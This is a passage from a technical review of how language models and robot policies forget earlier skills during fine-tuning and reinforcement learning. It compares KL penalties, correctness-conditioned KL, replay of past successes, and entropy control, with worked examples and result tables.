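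Suppose the frozen model gives a word a probability of 0.2 at some point in the text. If the word appears there 60% of the time, ordinary replay pulls its probability towards 0.6, while the KL penalty holds it at 0.2. Ordinary replay can therefore teach the model something new when the aim was to keep it unchanged.

The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data are not public, so they replayed data from another model, OLMo 3. Ordinary replay of this text caused more forgetting on tests of science and general knowledge than no replay. Using the same text with the KL penalty prevented almost all of the forgetting.

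A language model can also generate its own replay data. Given only a start-of-text marker, the Llama model produced passages that looked like pretraining data, such as the start of a medical paper or a piece of Python code. On such text, ordinary replay and the KL penalty have the same gradient on average, because the text was sampled from the frozen model's own probabilities, but ordinary replay is noisier. If the model has not changed, the KL gradient is exactly zero, while next-token training still raises the probability of whichever word comes next, and these updates cancel only over many samples. When a 205-million-parameter model learned mathematics, forgetting was lowest with the KL penalty and only slightly higher with ordinary replay.

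Even a KL penalty measured in the right place can prevent forgetting only if the model has spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of mostly English text, until it had little capacity left. When they then taught it Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English, and the KL coefficient only controlled the trade-off between the two. A model of the same size trained on far less text learned Spanish without losing English. Apart from the Verilog experiment, all their models were small.

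### Preserving only the correct answers

A penalty on old prompts still discourages any change in the old model's behavior there, including corrections of its mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), which applies the penalty only to correct answers.

Let Z be the probability that the current policy answers a prompt correctly, and Z_ref the same probability for the reference policy. Write π⁺ for the policy's distribution over its correct answers and π⁻ for its distribution over its wrong ones. Forward KL then splits into three parts:

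KL(π_ref ‖ π) = KL(Z_ref ‖ Z) + Z_ref · KL(π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺) + (1 − Z_ref) · KL(π_ref⁻ ‖ π⁻)

The first part compares the two success rates, and it penalises improvement as well as decline. The second part preserves the mixture of correct methods, and the third preserves the mixture of mistakes. CoKL keeps only KL(π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺).

The model from the previous section solves a problem by algebra in 40% of attempts, by trial and error in 9% and by drawing a graph in 1%, and gets it wrong in the rest. If it improves to 90% correct without changing the mix of methods among its correct answers or the mix of its wrong answers, the full forward KL is 0.51 nats, all of it from the change in accuracy, and CoKL is zero. If it instead stays at 50% correct but uses the three methods equally often, the full KL is 0.27 and CoKL is 0.53. The full penalty is therefore about twice as large for the improvement as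 for the change in methods.

As a result, the best policy under a full KL penalty still makes some errors, unless the reference makes none. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the best success rate under reverse KL is the resting point of the two-action equation with α = 0. If the reference is right 10% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.2 is right 94% of the time under reverse KL and 82% under forward KL. At β = 1, these figures fall to 23% and 32%. Under CoKL, the best policy is always right for any β, and it uses the correct methods in the same proportions as the reference.

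The researchers first checked this in a small simulated task with 200 possible answers, 12 of them correct. They compared CoKL with an entropy bonus and with several full KL penalties over a range of coefficients. At a similar success rate, CoKL kept more of the correct answers in use and kept their proportions closer to the original.

They then trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and afterwards on general conversation, where a separate model scored the replies. They applied the KL penalties to 512 stored mathematics prompts, or only to those the reference model could solve, never to the conversations. The table shows mathematics accuracy and the conversation score after the second stage. Conversation scores are comparable only within a column.

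| Penalty on old prompts | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the conversation stage) | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| None | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Reverse KL, all answers | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Forward KL, all answers | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Replay of correct answers | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
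| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

Adding a forward KL penalty on old prompts made the largest difference. In the 1.7B model, it reduced the drop in mathematics from 23.5 points to 6.5, with almost no effect on conversation. This supports Luo and colleagues' argument, although the experiment did not test a penalty on the conversation prompts for comparison. Using old prompts was not enough by itself, since reverse KL on the same prompts protected the 1.7B model much less and left the 4B model worse at mathematics than no penalty did. The 4B result may partly reflect a poor setting, because the researchers chose the coefficients on the 1.7B model, where the best of three values was 1 for forward KL and 0.001 for reverse KL.

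CoKL's own contribution is smaller. Compared with full forward KL, it improved conversation in all three models and left mathematics about the same. The clearest gain was in the 0.6B model, where it recovered all the conversation ability lost to the full penalty. CoKL takes more computation than plain GRPO. Its first training step took 323 seconds, compared with 205 for GRPO, but the other penalties took nearly as long.

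It may seem odd that CoKL preserves mathematics, because in its ideal form it would be zero for a model that had fallen from 60% correct to 1%, as long as the remaining correct answers showed the same mixture of methods. The reward keeps the success rate up when it comes from the same prompts as the penalty, but here it came from conversations.

The way training estimates the penalty explains part of this. One term makes stored correct answers more likely and another makes the model's current correct answers less likely, so only the mix of correct answers matters. If all eight of the model's attempts at a prompt are wrong, the second term disappears and the update simply trains on the stored answers. This happens for 0.4% of prompts when the success rate is 50%, for 43% when it is 10%, and for 92% when it is 1%. The method therefore pulls hardest towards correct answers on the prompts where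 the model has forgotten most. In the experiments, the second term disappeared for 16% of prompts with the smallest model and 3% with the largest. Shared weights may also help, since the probabilities of different correct answers depend on the same mathematical knowledge.

Of the penalties so far, CoKL comes closest to separating what a model should keep from what it should lose, but it selects for correct answers rather than useful behaviour. If 80% of the reference model's correct answers begin by needlessly restating the question, CoKL keeps that habit at 80%, just as it preserves the use of algebra. In Minecraft, it would stop protecting failed attempts to gather wood but still protect picking flowers on the way to a successful one. It also requires stored prompts and an automatic checker for the old task, so it cannot protect abilities that nobody thought to test.

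The reward for the new task doesn't determine which correct answers to reinforce, either. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, which introduces a method called RaPO, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that answers with the same reward can differ in their KL from the earlier policy. In the mathematics example, the algebraic and graphical solutions both receive a reward of 1, but the earlier model was 40 times as likely to write the algebraic one. Favouring correct answers that were more likely under the earlier model would reduce drift without lowering the reward. Whether it also reduces forgetting depends on how similar the new prompts are to the old ones.

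### Robot models that forget little

*Simple Recipe Works* found that large robot-control models forgot little without any of this protection when they learned one task after another by reinforcement learning with low-rank adapters. An adapter keeps a weight matrix frozen and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-32 correction has 1.6% as many trainable parameters as the full matrix.

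The adapters may explain the difference, since Luo and colleagues trained every weight, but adapters alone do not prevent forgetting. In Marek and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a model with adapters learned less and forgot more than one in which every weight was trained. Chavan and colleagues tested adapters designed to avoid the strongest directions in each weight matrix, and the model still lost 18 points on its other abilities. Both experiments were supervised, so adapters may work well only with on-policy training, which already keeps drift small.

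The tasks may matter as much. A robot that learns to open a drawer and then to move a cup often uses the same arm and camera and many of the same movements, so staying close to the old policy on the new task does much to keep it close on the old one. Medical images and grid routes have much less in common, and Luo and colleagues deliberately chose tasks the model didn't already know. A newly learned skill may also be more fragile than one supported by broad earlier practice. This would fit with what *SAMBAR* reports, that robot models forget less after practising many tasks. Model size alone doesn't prevent forgetting, since the 8B vision-language model still lost an average of 12 points on its first four tasks with GRPO.

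Two experiments would help separate these explanations. One would train the vision-language models on the same five tasks with low-rank adapters, and the other would train all the weights of the robot models. If the robot models still forgot little, the more likely reason would be the similarity of their tasks or the breadth of their earlier training.

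## Reasoning models on a fixed dataset: forgetting within one reinforcement learning run

In most of the experiments so far, a model forgot old skills after its task changed, or while it was still learning the early steps of a longer task. A language model can also forget while it trains on a fixed set of problems, drawn at random throughout. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* attributes this to the way a model generates its own training data in reinforcement learning, so the data change as the model changes, even though the problems stay the same. The paper calls this endogenous forgetting. It proposes storing correct answers and continuing to train on them, which prevented more forgetting than a KL penalty towards the starting model did.

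### Groups that give no signal

GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. The version in these experiments has no KL penalty and does not divide by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

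The problems that drive learning therefore depend on what the model can currently do. Early in training, the easier problems produce mixed groups and the hard ones produce only failures. Later, the easier problems produce only successes and drop out, while some of the hard ones begin to give a signal. A problem can also drop out at the other end, when the model gets worse at it:

| Success rate on the problem | Chance of at least one success in 8 answers |
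|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

At a success rate of 1%, a group contains a correct answer about once in 13 visits to the problem. In the paper's programming experiments, each batch holds 64 of 320 problems, so 13 visits take about 65 training steps. The mathematics dataset has about 53,000 problems, so with the same batch size, 13 visits take nearly 11,000 steps.

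Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the shared weights. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for the effect. An update on answer y to problem x changes the log-probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ by approximately

η · A(x, y) · [∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′)]

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage and the bracket is the dot product of two gradients. If the dot product is negative, reinforcing one answer makes the other less likely. Nguyen and colleagues recorded correct answers from the starting model and tracked their probabilities as GRPO trained it on mathematics. The updates increasingly lowered them.

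The two-action equation shows why a skill may never return. With groups of eight and a learning rate of 1, reward raises the log-odds of a correct answer by an average of ⅞ · p(1 − p) per visit, where p is the success rate. This is 0.14 at p = 0.2 but only 0.009 at p = 0.01. Suppose interference lowers the log-odds by 0.05 between visits. If the success rate on a problem starts above about 6%, it climbs to about 94% and stays there. If it starts below that, interference outweighs reward and the rate falls towards zero. The skill then returns only if training on other problems happens to raise the log-odds, which it can also do.

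Two other papers measured forgetting on mastered problems, those for which every sampled answer was correct. *MCPO* (Liao, Gao et al., 2026) found that these problems made up as much as a quarter of a batch, and that average accuracy on them fell to about 95% one training step later. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang et al., 2026) retested mastered problems during training, and 21% of the 1,275 retests gave both right and wrong answers.

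Both figures probably exaggerate the forgetting, because some problems pass the first test by luck. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get 16 out of 16 in 44% of tries. Its expected accuracy on a fresh sample is still 95%, so its measured accuracy would fall on average even if the model hadn't changed. Similarly, a model that solves a problem 97% of the time will give at least one wrong answer in 22% of groups of eight.

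Qin and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled comparison. Starting from one checkpoint, they brought the same mastered problems back into training either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. The longer the delay, the worse the model did on these problems compared with immediate review.

### Attained gain and unrecovered loss

Average accuracy can hide forgetting, because gains on some problems cancel losses on others. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* therefore splits the change in accuracy into two parts. Attained gain is the rise from a problem's initial success rate to its best so far, averaged over problems. Unrecovered loss is the average gap between that best and the current success rate. For example:

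| | Start | Halfway | End | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Problem B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The average rises at both checkpoints, although the model is worse at problem B than at the start. The overall improvement of 0.3 equals the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss.

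Both measures depend on a best score, which noise inflates. As a check, the researchers split each problem's sampled answers into two halves, used one half to pick the best checkpoint, and measured its accuracy on the other. This tends to underestimate the loss of accuracy, so a clearly positive loss is good evidence of real forgetting.

The paper also reports pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@64 mainly reflects the problems that a model solves rarely or never. A problem that the model solves in 10% of samples has a pass@64 of 99.9%, compared with 47% for one it solves in 1% of samples and 6% for one it solves in 0.1%. A large fall in pass@64 therefore means that the model has become very unlikely to produce correct answers to some problems.

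### The same answers in a different order

To test whether the shifting curriculum itself causes forgetting, the researchers reproduced it with supervised learning. They first ran GRPO and saved every correct answer that had a positive advantage. They then trained two copies of the starting model on these answers in a single pass, one in the order GRPO had generated them and the other in shuffled order. The tasks were competition mathematics, programming, and logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie.

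| Task and model | Pass@1: ordered | Pass@1: shuffled | Pass@64: ordered | Pass@64: shuffled | Unrecovered loss: ordered | Unrecovered loss: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0 | 47.9 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.2 | 26.0 | 51.9 | 59.4 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Maths, Llama 3.2 3B | 21.5 | 22.2 | 46.8 | 52.1 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.1 | 64.8 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
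| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 | 57.0 | 71.2 | 77.6 | 12.4 | 4.3 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7 | 62.8 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 7.3 | 2.8 |

The original order led to higher unrecovered loss in all six cases and lower final accuracy in four. The answers and training settings were identical, so the order must have caused the difference. But the original order also led to a higher attained gain in every case, perhaps because training ended on answers from the most capable versions of the model.

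Zero-advantage groups explain only part of this. The original order still caused more forgetting in all six cases when the experiment was repeated with correct answers from all-correct groups included, which kept mastered problems in the data. As the model changes, it also writes different answers to the same problem, so training can shift from one method to another even if the mix of problems stays constant.

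Shuffling isn't possible in real reinforcement learning because it would require answers that the model has not yet written, but earlier answers can be mixed in. When the researchers added this replay to the ordered runs, unrecovered loss fell and pass@64 rose in all six cases. Accuracy fell in three of them, by 2.6 points on the logic puzzles and by about 1 point in two of the programming runs.

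### Replaying past successes

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the training procedure stores each correct answer the model generates. Every update adds a supervised term, weighted by 0.1, to the usual GRPO objective to make a sample of the stored answers more likely. This term minimises forward KL from the distribution of past successes, and it still trains the model when every new answer to a problem is wrong.

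Easy problems would soon dominate the store, because the model solves them most often. The method therefore chooses a problem with probability proportional to

(1 − last measured success rate) × cooldown

The cooldown drops to 0 when the problem is replayed and climbs back to 1 over one pass through the dataset. A problem with a 25% success rate, replayed half a pass ago, has a weight of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. A problem with a 90% success rate that has never been replayed has a weight of 0.1.

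| Task and model | Pass@1: standard | Pass@1: replay | Pass@64: start | Pass@64: standard | Pass@64: replay | Unrecovered loss: standard | Unrecovered loss: replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4 | 96.6 | 76.4 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Cryptarithm, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 | 58.6 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.1 | 25.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 62.7 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
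| Maths, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 | 19.9 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.7 | 67.0 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 83.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 | 59.6 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 77.9 | 9.1 | 6.6 |

The average score of Qwen3-8B, the largest model, rose despite substantial forgetting. Standard training on mathematics had an attained gain of 28.2 points and an unrecovered loss of 17.5. With replay, the attained gain fell to 22.1 points, but the unrecovered loss fell to 4.5, so the model finished 6.9 points higher than with standard training.

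Replay reduced attained gain in all six mathematics and programming runs, by 1.6 to 6.1 points. Any improvement in final accuracy on these tasks came from preventing losses. The improvement was negligible for Llama on mathematics and for Qwen2.5 on programming, and Llama's final accuracy on programming fell by 0.9 points. A possible drawback of replay is that if the model first solved a problem by a roundabout method, training on the stored answer keeps making that method more likely after the model has found a better one.

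Replay also did not fully preserve the models' initial abilities. On mathematics and programming, pass@64 ended 1 to 3 points below its initial value with replay, compared with 6 to 17 points below with standard training.

The replay runs had the same number of gradient steps as the standard runs but more training data per step. They used one stored answer for every two new ones, except on Cryptarithm, where they used two. Reusing stored answers saves compute because the model does not have to generate them again, but some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

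### Cryptarithm: when the signal disappears

A cryptarithm is an addition problem with letters in place of digits, and the solver must work out which digit each letter stands for. At the start, Qwen2.5-3B solved these puzzles in 0.4% of attempts. If every puzzle had that success rate, a group of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer about 6% of the time, or for about eight puzzles in each batch of 128.

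With standard training, accuracy improved quickly and then largely stopped improving within 150 steps. The share of training puzzles with any nonzero advantage fell rapidly to zero. Final pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, which is consistent with this drop. The model solved about a third of the test puzzles on essentially every attempt and the rest on none of 64 attempts, so more sampling would have produced almost no groups with both correct and incorrect attempts. With replay, the model recovered puzzles it had stopped solving, puzzles continued to produce nonzero advantages for longer, and accuracy reached 58.6%.

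The researchers attribute the early stop to forgetting, yet unrecovered loss in the standard run was only 0.2 points, less than with replay. Forgetting can still be the cause, because unrecovered loss gives little weight to skills the model has barely begun to learn. If the initial success rate is 0.4%, losing half of those successes adds only 0.2 points. But the model could learn the remaining puzzles only by starting from those rare successes. Baker and colleagues suspected a similar loss in Minecraft.

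Restoring the missing signal did not work as well as replay, which suggests that its absence is not the whole problem. The researchers tested this on programming by comparing each answer's reward with the average of the last 64 or 128 rewards for the same problem, instead of the current group's average. If a quarter of those rewards were successes, eight new failures each have an advantage of −0.25 instead of zero. Accuracy was higher than with standard training, but unrecovered loss was much higher than with replay and pass@64 was lower. A negative advantage makes the latest wrong answers less likely without directly making the forgotten correct answer more likely.

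### KL penalties and learning rates

The researchers also tested the usual alternative, a reverse KL penalty towards the starting model, with coefficients β of 0.001 and 0.01. On mathematics, both coefficients reduced attained gain, yet unrecovered loss remained higher than with replay, and neither matched replay's final pass@1 or pass@64. On programming, the stronger penalty reduced forgetting and preserved most of the initial pass@64, but its attained gain was far below replay's.

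The researchers attribute the difference to what the starting models could already do. Before training, pass@64 on programming was 81% to 86%, so most of the skills worth keeping were already in the reference policy. On mathematics it was 60% to 77%, which left more skills to acquire during the run.

A fixed reference cannot protect those later skills. If the starting model solves a problem 5% of the time and training raises this to 90%, the penalty pulls the success rate back towards 5%, adding to the interference. The penalty supports the skill only once the success rate has fallen below 5%, and then only very weakly. At a success rate of 1% and β = 0.01, the two-action equation gives an upward pull from the penalty about 50 times weaker than the average pull from reward, which is already small. Resetting the reference during the run is one way to avoid this problem.

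In a sweep of learning rates from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ on mathematics, standard training collapsed at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶, and adding the KL penalty did not consistently prevent this. Replay remained stable at both rates, and the higher learning rate let it reach good accuracy sooner. Even at 6 × 10⁻⁶, replay gained more and forgot less than training with the KL penalty did at 3 × 10⁻⁶. One likely reason is that a large update can make a correct answer so rare that the model stops sampling it, and reverse KL has little effect on such answers.

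Nguyen and colleagues found that clipping, which limits how far a PPO or GRPO update can change a token's probability, has a weakness similar to that of the KL penalty in the previous section. It applied only to the problems in the training batch. The frequency of changes beyond the limit stayed steady on those problems but kept rising on others.

### Forward KL to the starting model

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that models trained with reverse KL, or with no KL term, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. They attribute this to reverse KL narrowing the policy to a single style of solution. The objective alone does not imply such narrowing, because the best policy under reverse KL keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. A more plausible explanation is that reverse KL pulls only weakly on rare answers.

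Their method sorts the training problems before the run begins. For problems that the starting model almost always solves, it uses no reward training, only a forward KL term that keeps the starting model's correct answers likely. For the remaining problems, it uses reward training with no KL term. In effect, the method replays the starting model's successes while leaving the model free to change where it was weak. The method improved both pass@1 and pass@k over GRPO on mathematics and database queries.

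Nguyen and colleagues also use forward KL towards the starting model, and they apply reward only to problems on which the model's single most likely answer is wrong. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.6 | 66.9 |
| GRPO | 29.4 | 60.7 |
| Selected problems with forward KL | 30.4 | 71.7 |

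The method changes both the problems and the penalty, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

Training also removed a skill that was useful on Minerva. The Qwen2.5-Math models can reason by writing code or ordinary prose. Prose was initially more accurate on the training problems, so GRPO gradually replaced code with prose, even though code was more accurate on Minerva. Performance fell on the Minerva problems that the model had been solving with code. Ordinary reward differences favoured prose, so zero-advantage groups are not needed to explain this loss.

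Neither forward-KL method specifically protects skills learned during the run, because both take their reference answers from the starting model. Replay can protect these skills because its store of successes grows throughout the run.

### Protecting newly mastered problems

A KL penalty can protect skills learned later in training if its reference policy is updated along with the model. Liao and colleagues apply a penalty only to problems the model has mastered, using the policy just before each gradient step as the reference. The penalty is zero until the divergence exceeds a set margin, which leaves room for small changes. This method improved both pass@1 and pass@k on three mathematics benchmarks. But like the penalty inside PPO, it can only slow gradual drift, not stop it.

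Qin and colleagues instead put mastered problems back into training. Their method keeps these problems in a queue and, at every fifth step, draws up to 10% of the batch from it. The model writes new answers to each problem. If all are correct, the problem leaves the queue; otherwise it returns to the end. Reviewed problems make up only about 2% of the training prompts, yet the method raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on eight benchmarks from 60.3 to 64.1. In the same comparison, the method of Liao and colleagues reached 61.3.

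Reviewing previously seen problems at random, instead of choosing mastered ones, still raised the average to 62.9, over two thirds of the full gain. Increasing the share of review from 2% to 4% or 10% gave smaller gains, possibly because the extra review displaced new problems.

Review with fresh answers works only while the model still gives some correct ones. Stored answers do not have this limitation, so they should help most when successes are rare. Results from *Good Experience Maximization* (2026) are consistent with this. Its method, GEM, trains the policy towards a mixture of past and newly found successes, and performed about as well as leading methods in general and better when rewards were sparse.

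## Long and repeated training runs: controlling entropy and resetting the reference

Replay can bring back a correct answer that a model has stopped giving. Without replay, the model learns only from its current samples, which tend to become more alike over a long reinforcement learning run. This entropy collapse can stall progress on the current task and leave a poor starting point for the next one. In a long run, a KL penalty whose reference dates from the start of training also increasingly pulls the model away from what it has learned since.

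### Why entropy collapses

Reward does not always lower entropy. Suppose the better of two actions has a probability of 0.2, so the policy's entropy is 0.50 nats. As training raises this probability to 0.5, entropy rises to 0.69. It then falls to 0.20 by the time the probability reaches 0.95. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the general rule for a policy with a separate parameter for each action:

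change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a) · A(a))

Here η is the learning rate and A(a) is the advantage. The covariance is positive when likely actions tend to be good ones. This is usually true of a pretrained language model, so training mostly lowers its entropy. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the covariance stayed positive throughout.

A collapsed policy has trouble learning a new objective, partly because it rarely samples the behaviour that the new reward would reinforce and partly because its gradient is smaller. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical result that entropy limits the size of the policy gradient. In the two-action example, the reward gradient is Δ · p(1 − p), which is at most Δ/2 times the entropy. At an entropy of 0.05 nats, the gradient is therefore at most 0.025Δ, a tenth of its maximum.

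### Must a higher score cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. A simple curve fitted the relation between the validation score R and the entropy H:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

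The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, for example, the score is 0.25 at an entropy of 0.6 and 0.47 at an entropy of 0.1. It cannot exceed 0.5, its value at zero entropy. A curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted the final scores of the Qwen2.5 models with a typical error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

The curve describes runs in which nothing controls entropy, and Cui and colleagues warn that it may not be universal. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that a model can improve without losing entropy. They held a model's entropy near its starting level while training it on mathematics. Its score on a mathematics competition still rose, and it finished with a higher score than a model whose entropy had collapsed.

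*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) found that entropy over the whole run matters more than its final value. Runs with low entropy throughout scored worse, but differences in entropy only in the last steps had little effect. This makes sense if entropy helps by letting the model find better answers during training. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) also concludes that changes in entropy are not directly tied to performance.

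### Too small or too large an entropy coefficient

The obvious remedy is an entropy bonus, but the range of useful coefficients is narrow. Two sweeps of α, both on language models, gave these results:

| α | Cui and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | – | Entropy collapses further |
| 0 | Entropy collapses | Entropy collapses |
| 0.0001 | Little effect | – |
| 0.001 | Little effect | Less collapse |
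| 0.002 | – | Entropy keeps rising late in the run |
| 0.005 | Entropy is stable | – |
| 0.01 | Entropy explodes | – |

A coefficient of 0.002 was too high in one setup, while 0.005 was about right in the other. Even the stable setting scored no better than the other methods Cui and colleagues tried.

The two-action example does not show why too large a coefficient is so destructive, because its policy can become no more random than a coin flip. A language model chooses among perhaps 150,000 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense in any given place. Suppose one token is right and raises the expected reward by 0.1 compared with any other. With no KL penalty, the formula for many actions gives the right token a resting probability of

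e^(0.1/α) / (e^(0.1/α) + 149,999)

The probability of the right token is 0.9997 at α = 0.005 but only 0.13 at α = 0.01. At α = 0.01, each wrong token is still very unlikely, but together they have most of the probability. With only two actions, the same increase in α would lower the probability of the right action by less than 0.0001.

Other settings also affect entropy, so the right α depends on them. Jin and colleagues used no entropy bonus in a set of runs that differed only in the number of updates per batch of answers. Entropy ended at 0.118 with one update and 0.018 with four. With one update per batch, cutting the training set from about 17,000 problems to 616 similar ones lowered the final entropy to 0.024.

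Clipping also affects entropy. With the usual limit of 20%, one batch can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to at most about 0.012, while the limit has no effect on a token that starts at 0.9. Raising the upper limit to 28%, known as clip-higher, gives rare tokens more room to grow, which helps maintain entropy. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding log-probabilities to 16 bits can lower entropy, because the rounding error makes tokens whose probability is rising reach the upper limit too soon.

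### Does higher entropy preserve other skills?

No published study appears to vary α alone and measure the loss of earlier skills. Jin and colleagues come closest. They measured entropy, the variety of answers and overconfidence in their α sweep, but tested other skills mainly in runs that controlled entropy in different ways. All of these runs trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics only.

| Training | Final entropy | Maths, pass@1 | Programming, pass@1 | Instructions, pass@1 | Instructions, pass@64 |
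|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 3.6 | 22.7 | 80.5 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1 | 7.9 | 30.2 | 72.9 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0 | 12.4 | 29.8 | 70.4 |
| Entropy bonus with a target of 0.2 | 0.20 | 43.1 | 7.2 | 31.3 | 68.9 |
| Entropy bonus with a target of 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4 | 6.3 | 29.7 | 69.8 |
| Clip-higher | 0.54 | 44.0 | 5.9 | 31.4 | 66.2 |
| No training on positive advantages | 0.88 | 42.7 | 3.6 | 33.7 | 62.1 |

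Higher entropy did not preserve the ability to follow instructions. Average accuracy improved in every run, but pass@64 fell, and it fell most in the run with the highest entropy.

Programming accuracy was also lower in the runs with higher entropy. One likely reason is that Jin and colleagues sampled the answers at full randomness, and a single bad token can break a program. A lower-entropy model samples fewer bad tokens even if it has learned no more about programming.

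These results fit the two-action equation. An entropy bonus can keep alternatives available for later training, but it does not preserve an old skill.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found similar evidence in driving agents, training SAC and two other algorithms on four parking tasks in turn. SAC includes an entropy bonus and also learns from a store of past attempts. It kept its old skills only while enough attempts from the old tasks remained in the store, so keeping them depended on the stored attempts and not on the entropy bonus alone.

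### Controllers that adjust a coefficient

Because the right coefficient changes during a run, some methods measure the quantity they want to control and adjust the coefficient to match. VPT's decay schedule, by contrast, followed a fixed course whatever the policy did. Lambert gives the rule that Ziegler and colleagues used for the KL coefficient in 2019:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

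new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose β is 0.2, the target is 6 nats per answer and the measured KL is 9. The error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises to 0.2 × 1.02 = 0.204. If the next measurement is 5.4, the error is −0.1 and β falls to 0.204 × 0.99 = 0.202. Since β can change by at most 2% per step, doubling it takes about 35 steps. An early version of PPO reacted faster, doubling or halving its coefficient when the divergence moved away from the target.

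This controller can make an unused skill easier to lose. During a low-reward stretch, the policy may move very little at first, so KL stays below the target and β keeps falling. After 200 steps at the maximum rate, β drops from 0.2 to 0.0035, leaving little protection against later interference. The target also limits only total drift, and losing a rare behaviour adds very little to that total.

A target-entropy controller adjusts α instead. In the version that Jin and colleagues used, the bonus is active only when entropy is below the target. A stored coefficient c rises by a fixed step after each measurement below the target and falls by the same step otherwise. With a target of 0.2, a step of 0.0005 and c starting at 0.001, three updates might look like this:

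| Measured entropy | α for this update | c afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |
| 0.17 | 0.0015 | 0.002 |
| 0.22 | 0 | 0.0015 |

The bonus switches off once entropy recovers, so it cannot keep pushing the model towards noise, but someone still has to choose the target entropy. In the Continual World robot-arm experiments, SAC adjusted α so that the spread of the robot's actions matched a target standard deviation of 0.089. The researchers chose this value over 0.03 and 0.3 because it gave the best scores at the end of training on each task, which measures how well the robot learns new tasks but not how well it remembers old ones.

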